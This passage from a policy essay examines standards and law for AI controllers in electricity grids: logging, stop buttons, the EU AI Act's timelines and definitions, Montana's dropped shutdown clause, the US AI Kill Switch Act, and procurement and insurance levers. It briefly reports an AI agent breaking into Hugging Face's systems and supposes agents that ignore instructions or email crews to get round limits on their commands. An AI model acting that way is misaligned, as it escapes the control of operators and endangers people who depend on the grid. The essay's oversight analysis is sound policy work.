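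Open-ended actions are harder to fit into a standard. A battery controller's output is a number of megawatts, which needs one data item. If vendor C's agent can open or close any of ten breakers at each of five steps, it has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. No complete list of actions is possible for an agent that can also write emails or code. It might email a crew to ask them to open a breaker by hand, and no limit on its electronic commands to the breakers would prevent that.

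For agents, the shell should therefore surround the tools instead of the model. The agent could submit only a few types of request, such as "open breaker" and "close breaker", and a conventional program would check each sequence of requests against the current state of the network before a dispatcher saw it. This works well for switching but gives up much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

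Standardisation becomes even harder when one agent delegates work to others. A planning agent from vendor C might call a forecasting agent from a second company, which relies on a model from a third. A single "model version" field can't describe that chain, and approving each agent separately is little evidence of how they behave together. Standards bodies have barely begun to address this problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC's draft guidance on human oversight, which went to a vote in November 2025, doesn't treat such combinations as a unit.

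## What the law requires and who writes the standards

No law yet requires AI controllers from different vendors to share an interface. The EU's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require some AI systems in critical infrastructure to keep logs and to give people a way to stop them. But it is hard to tell which controllers the Act covers, and the standards meant to supply the technical detail are late.

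### Logs and a stop button

The Act places most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs should help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and let the *provider* (here, the vendor) and the *deployer* (the utility) monitor how it works in practice. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate the evening of swinging voltage but too short to compare one winter with the next.

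Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it. It calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez) that halts the system in a safe state. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The mention of a safe state makes the rule better than one that requires only an off switch. On feeder 12, for example, the inverter has to keep absorbing reactive power after the AI stops. But as Perez points out, stopping rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may order the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. If vendor A offered a button on its website and vendor B a switch on each of its 40 devices, both could well satisfy Article 14, and the dispatcher would have to work with two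 unrelated stop functions.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, infrastructure AI has to meet three conditions:

- It is a "safety component".
- Its intended use is in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
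- The government has designated the organisation that uses it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Because of the last condition, the same voltage controller could be high-risk at one utility but not at a neighboring one. Operators don't have to tell vendors whether they have this designation; they can write the high-risk requirements into their tenders instead.

The first condition causes the most trouble. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples from the draft guidelines, includes these:

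| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand to optimise the grid |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water monitoring system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has separate safety systems |
| Roads | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
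| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Predicting network load or optimising the network |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. On the same page, another anomaly detector falls outside the high-risk category because it only flags odd patterns in grid data for a human operator to check. Two utilities could run identical software that is classified differently, depending on how the vendor described its purpose.

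The consultation on the draft guidelines ended on 23 June 2026, and two weeks later lawmakers changed the definition of "safety component" that the guidelines interpret. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety component as one whose purpose is either to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, the provider determines the purpose, and software intended only for efficiency, convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function.

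Vendor A's software runs batteries for market revenue, so it has no safety function in this sense. But the second half of the definition might cover it, because people could be in danger if it failed and an island grid lost 300 MW. The same uncertainty applies to vendor B's voltage control. Vendor C's agent isn't an AI controller, but it helps dispatchers decide what to switch off. The Act may cover it most clearly of the three, since it looks most like the Commission's high-risk electricity example. This reading is tentative, and regulators may well take a broader view of controllers.

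### The dates after the 2026 changes

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them less than a month before that date:

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts |
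| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union gives late standards, late guidance and slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of an old design. If a vendor sells one controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. A water company that counts as a public authority still has to comply by August 2030, even if it uses an older system.

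This exemption is rather poorly suited to software that learns. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, vendor B has a reason to leave an outdated model in service, because an update would make the whole Act apply to that product. If it doesn't, the controller could change its behaviour every three months and stay exempt.

The rules are clearer for a system that has already been assessed under the Act. CEN, adapting the Act's definition, describes a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Vendor B could therefore describe its quarterly retraining in advance, much as makers of medical devices do in the United States.

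The 2026 regulation also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A vendor that puts AI into a pump or turbine may therefore have to look there for its duties on logging and stopping.

### How a standard gives a presumption of compliance

The Act sets out what a system must be able to do but leaves the engineering to *harmonised standards*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on a particular legal requirement. Their experts draft it and national members comment. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

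After that, a product that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*. If a regulator doubts vendor B's logs, the regulator has to prove that they fall short, whereas a vendor that didn't follow the standard would have to show that its product meets the legal requirements. Using the standard is voluntary, but few vendors would choose the extra work of doing without it.

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including logging and human oversight. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, is writing them:

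| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; public comment in Germany closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |

The entries on quality and risk management come from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

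In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The logging standard will miss that target by about five months even if it stays on its current schedule. The Commission will review it afterwards, and its planned publication is only six months before the rules apply.

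The content of the standards matters more to the hypothetical utility than their delay. CEN describes the logging draft as not specific to any sector, and the project page for the human oversight draft uses the same words. Neither is likely to define a battery's stop command or the fields of a grid controller's log. A vendor could therefore earn the presumption of conformity with a private log format and its own stop button design.

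A power-sector standard could still build on this work. Smith explains that under the 1991 Vienna Agreement, ISO usually leads on technical content and CEN adds whatever European law requires. The European draft on logging follows this pattern by building on ISO/IEC 24970. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement for electrical standards, so an international interface standard for grid controllers would have an established route to adoption in Europe.

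### The clause that Montana dropped

In 2025, Montana came close to adopting a simple, general requirement that users of infrastructure AI be able to stop it. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, covered critical infrastructure that AI controlled "in whole or in part". The bill would have required whoever used the AI to be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt and, every year, test a fallback that could run the facility without the AI.

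The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) only requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy, and they may do so after the AI is already running. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan that the operator has prepared under federal rules is enough to meet the requirement.

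The final law also covers fewer systems, applying only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counts 22 categories of critical facility under state law, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, but describes the requirement as narrow.

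The list of recognised frameworks includes an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. The error remains in the state's published code.

The change may also make a future shutdown rule harder to defend. The law mainly protects a right to use computers, so the state may restrict that use only for a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest, but the final law lists having a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could still accept a shutdown rule, but its supporters could no longer argue that the law itself lists shutdown as a compelling interest.

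The original clause would have given every operator in the state a reason to ask vendors for a working stop mechanism and a tested fallback. It would not have created a common interface, because each operator could have complied in a different way.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

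The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it has little to do with ordinary AI controllers. Vendor A's and vendor B's software would fall far below both figures, but the language model that vendor C rents might be above them.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated response. The department might first order a developer to limit access or disable one capability, and only later to shut down the whole model. An AI that ignores instructions in critical infrastructure could trigger this response. Developers might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. They would have to preserve the model and its operating records, and notify users where possible.

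Under such an order, someone outside the utility would start the shutdown. Vendor C's agent might stop in the middle of a storm, or keep running on an older model that the utility had never tested. Something similar has already happened without the bill. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the public one returned on 1 July. A utility that relied on it would have needed another way to work for almost three weeks.

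As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts bipartisan interest in AI safety bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

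Binding rules on stopping AI are rare elsewhere too. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. The ten-parameter stop command proposed earlier is meant to fill these gaps. Perez counted rules about AI, so the survey may leave out general equipment rules that also apply to AI controllers, such as the EU's five-second limit for generators.

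Perez would require operators to maintain a way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone can halt it. For vendor A's AI, that would mean the battery sites as well as the cloud.

### The committees and the gap between them

Several bodies are working on parts of the problem:

| Body | Field | Work that bears on AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TC 57 | Communication in power systems | IEC 61850, the Common Information Model and the IEC 62351 security series |
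| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI in general | ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and TS 8200 on controllability |
| IEC SC 65A, jointly with SC 42 | Functional safety | The TS 22440 series, in draft |
| IEC Systems Committee for Smart Energy | Coordination between energy committees | A possible link between TC 57 and SC 42 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI standards for European law | The drafts on logging and human oversight |
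| IEEE | Electrical engineering | IEEE 1547 for small generators, COMTRADE (with IEC) and a standard on fail-safe autonomous systems |
| NIST | US measurement and standards agency | A voluntary framework for AI risk |

NIST is also developing a version of its framework for critical infrastructure, according to *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, an article by ANSI, which coordinates American standards. The new version should help utilities decide which risks to manage, but such frameworks don't normally define messages between machines.

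TC 57 is well placed to standardise the interface because it already maintains the data models that grid equipment uses. Its chair, Gilles Nativel, works for the French distribution company Enedis. In the interview *AI is revolutionizing the way we have to think about our standards* (Bischofberger, 2026), he said that committees would have to standardise interaction with AI models as well as data exchange, and called this a very complex task.

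Nativel described the work as longer term. It includes working out how to represent an AI's results, deal with uncertainty, and connect AI to operational systems "in a safe and interoperable way". The committee's current projects cover other subjects, such as engineering tools, remote maintenance, cyber security, and connecting electric vehicles and smart homes to the grid.

Nativel also said that TC 57 needed to understand SC 42's work better and did not want to duplicate it. The two committees might form a joint working group or cooperate through the smart-energy committee. Nativel mentioned a possible workshop with SC 42's experts at IEC's General Meeting in Hamburg, but whether it took place is unclear.

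Even if TC 57 opened a project in January 2027 and finished it in 33 months, the standard would not appear until about October 2029, almost two years after the EU's high-risk rules take effect. Thirty-three months is the time planned just for rearranging part 7-4 of IEC 61850.

### Standardise now or wait

Some people would see that delay as an advantage. A committee that writes a standard early may freeze a design before anyone knows what works. For example, it might require every controller to report a single confidence score and later find that nobody can interpret it. Small vendors would also have to pay for certification before they had many customers.

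A minimum standard may also become the most that anyone does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument against the Kill Switch Act. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies may settle for a "lowest common denominator" and stop competing on safety, which would leave "a sort of false baseline". Technical standards carry the same risk. 3GPP's rules for mobile networks, for instance, only recommend that operators be able to switch an AI function on and off.

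When CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. A complainant had already questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of JTC 21's experts, according to a European Ombudsman document.

Delay makes a common standard harder to adopt. Every year, utilities install more controllers with proprietary logs and stop functions, and operators write procedures around them. A vendor with a large installed base then has good reason to resist any standard that differs from its own product. In a mild example from Australia, older rooftop solar systems still respond less reliably than newer ones that use a common protocol.

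Here is a rough comparison with invented figures. Suppose utilities install 1,000 AI controllers a year, and waiting would delay the standard by three years. Fitting an adapter to an old controller costs €2,000, so waiting would cost:

3,000 × €2,000 = €6 million

Acting now adds €500 to the price of each controller, or €1.5 million in total. But the early standard may turn out to be wrong, and all 3,000 controllers would then need the €2,000 adapter after all. If the chance of this is *p*, acting now costs:

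€1.5 million + *p* × €6 million

Acting now is cheaper as long as *p* is below 75%. If compliance added €1,500 to the price instead of €500, the limit would fall to 25%. The comparison leaves out the cost of any accident that a working stop might prevent in the meantime, and that cost could easily outweigh everything else.

Engineers have decades of experience with stop categories, ramps, time stamps and ranks of authority, so a committee could standardise them now with little risk of getting them wrong. Measures of confidence and drift are much less settled, and the permitted actions of a language-model agent are less settled still. Waiting a few years to standardise these is sensible, provided that vendors publish what they use in the meantime.

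The EU's experience supports standardising the settled parts early. Lawmakers set a date for the high-risk rules assuming that standards would be ready, and had to postpone it when they were not. If the power sector waits for a legal duty before agreeing on a stop command, it too could face a deadline without a finished standard.

### What vendors and operators stand to gain

A common interface makes it easier for customers to switch vendors. If the dispatcher's screens, scripts and training work with any battery controller, the utility can replace vendor A's software without changing much else. This would weaken established vendors' hold on their customers somewhat and let newer vendors sell to utilities that now buy everything from one supplier. A company that sells both the AI and the control system underneath it has the least to gain.

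Detailed logs create a legal risk for vendors. If vendor A's record shows that its model sent a command for 260 MW when the limit was 200 MW, the utility's lawyers will want to use it as evidence against the vendor. A vendor whose products work well might still welcome the logs, because they would also show when the utility was at fault.

The AI Act also gives vendor B an incentive to advertise "better voltage quality" rather than "protection from dangerous voltage". The provider determines a system's purpose, so the first description makes high-risk duties less likely, even for the same software. The part of the definition about dangerous failures limits this tactic, but regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will apply it.

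Operators would benefit most from common standards, but each has little reason to help write them. Sending an engineer to committee meetings for three years might cost one utility €100,000, and every utility in the world could use the result, so many will prefer to let others pay. Some may also be uneasy about records that show how slowly their dispatchers reacted.

### Procurement, grid codes and insurance

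Procurement is the quickest lever because it needs no new law. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that procurement rules can make technical expectations a condition of selling to the state. Many water companies and some power companies are publicly owned, so this could reach much of the market. A tender issued today could require:

- the model's version and hash on request;
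- a core set of log fields, with times in UTC;
- a stop path that works without the vendor's cloud;
- a test of that path at every site before the final payment;
- a free upgrade to a common interface within two years of its publication.

One utility with 15 battery sites has little power to insist on all these requirements, and vendor A may decline to bid. A vendor would find it much harder to refuse twenty utilities that used the same wording. ANSI also argues for shared criteria, so that procurement teams examine the AI in commercial products consistently.

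Grid codes are stronger because equipment that doesn't comply can't connect. They could require every large battery to accept a standard stop command, whoever supplied its software. But the EU's current code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, excludes batteries, so its five-second rule would not apply to vendor A's fleet. A rule for customers connecting to the grid would not cover vendor B's controllers either, because the utility owns them. The energy regulator would have to cover those separately, for example by refusing to let the utility recover the cost of controllers that lack a tested stop.

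Insurers could reward utilities that do more than the rules require. Suppose an AI controller has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 million in damage, an expected annual loss of €500,000. If a tested stop path halved the damage, it would save the insurer an average of €250,000 a year, and the insurer could return part of that as a lower premium. Utilities could spend the savings on regular drills.

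Nobody knows whether the right figure is a half or a tenth, because insurers have very few claims involving AI controllers. Insurers may exclude a risk they cannot price. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. These would affect vendor C's agent more than the other two products. Audit records in a common format would eventually let insurers compare losses across vendors, but building up enough claims would take years. Insurance is therefore likely to follow a standard rather than bring one about.
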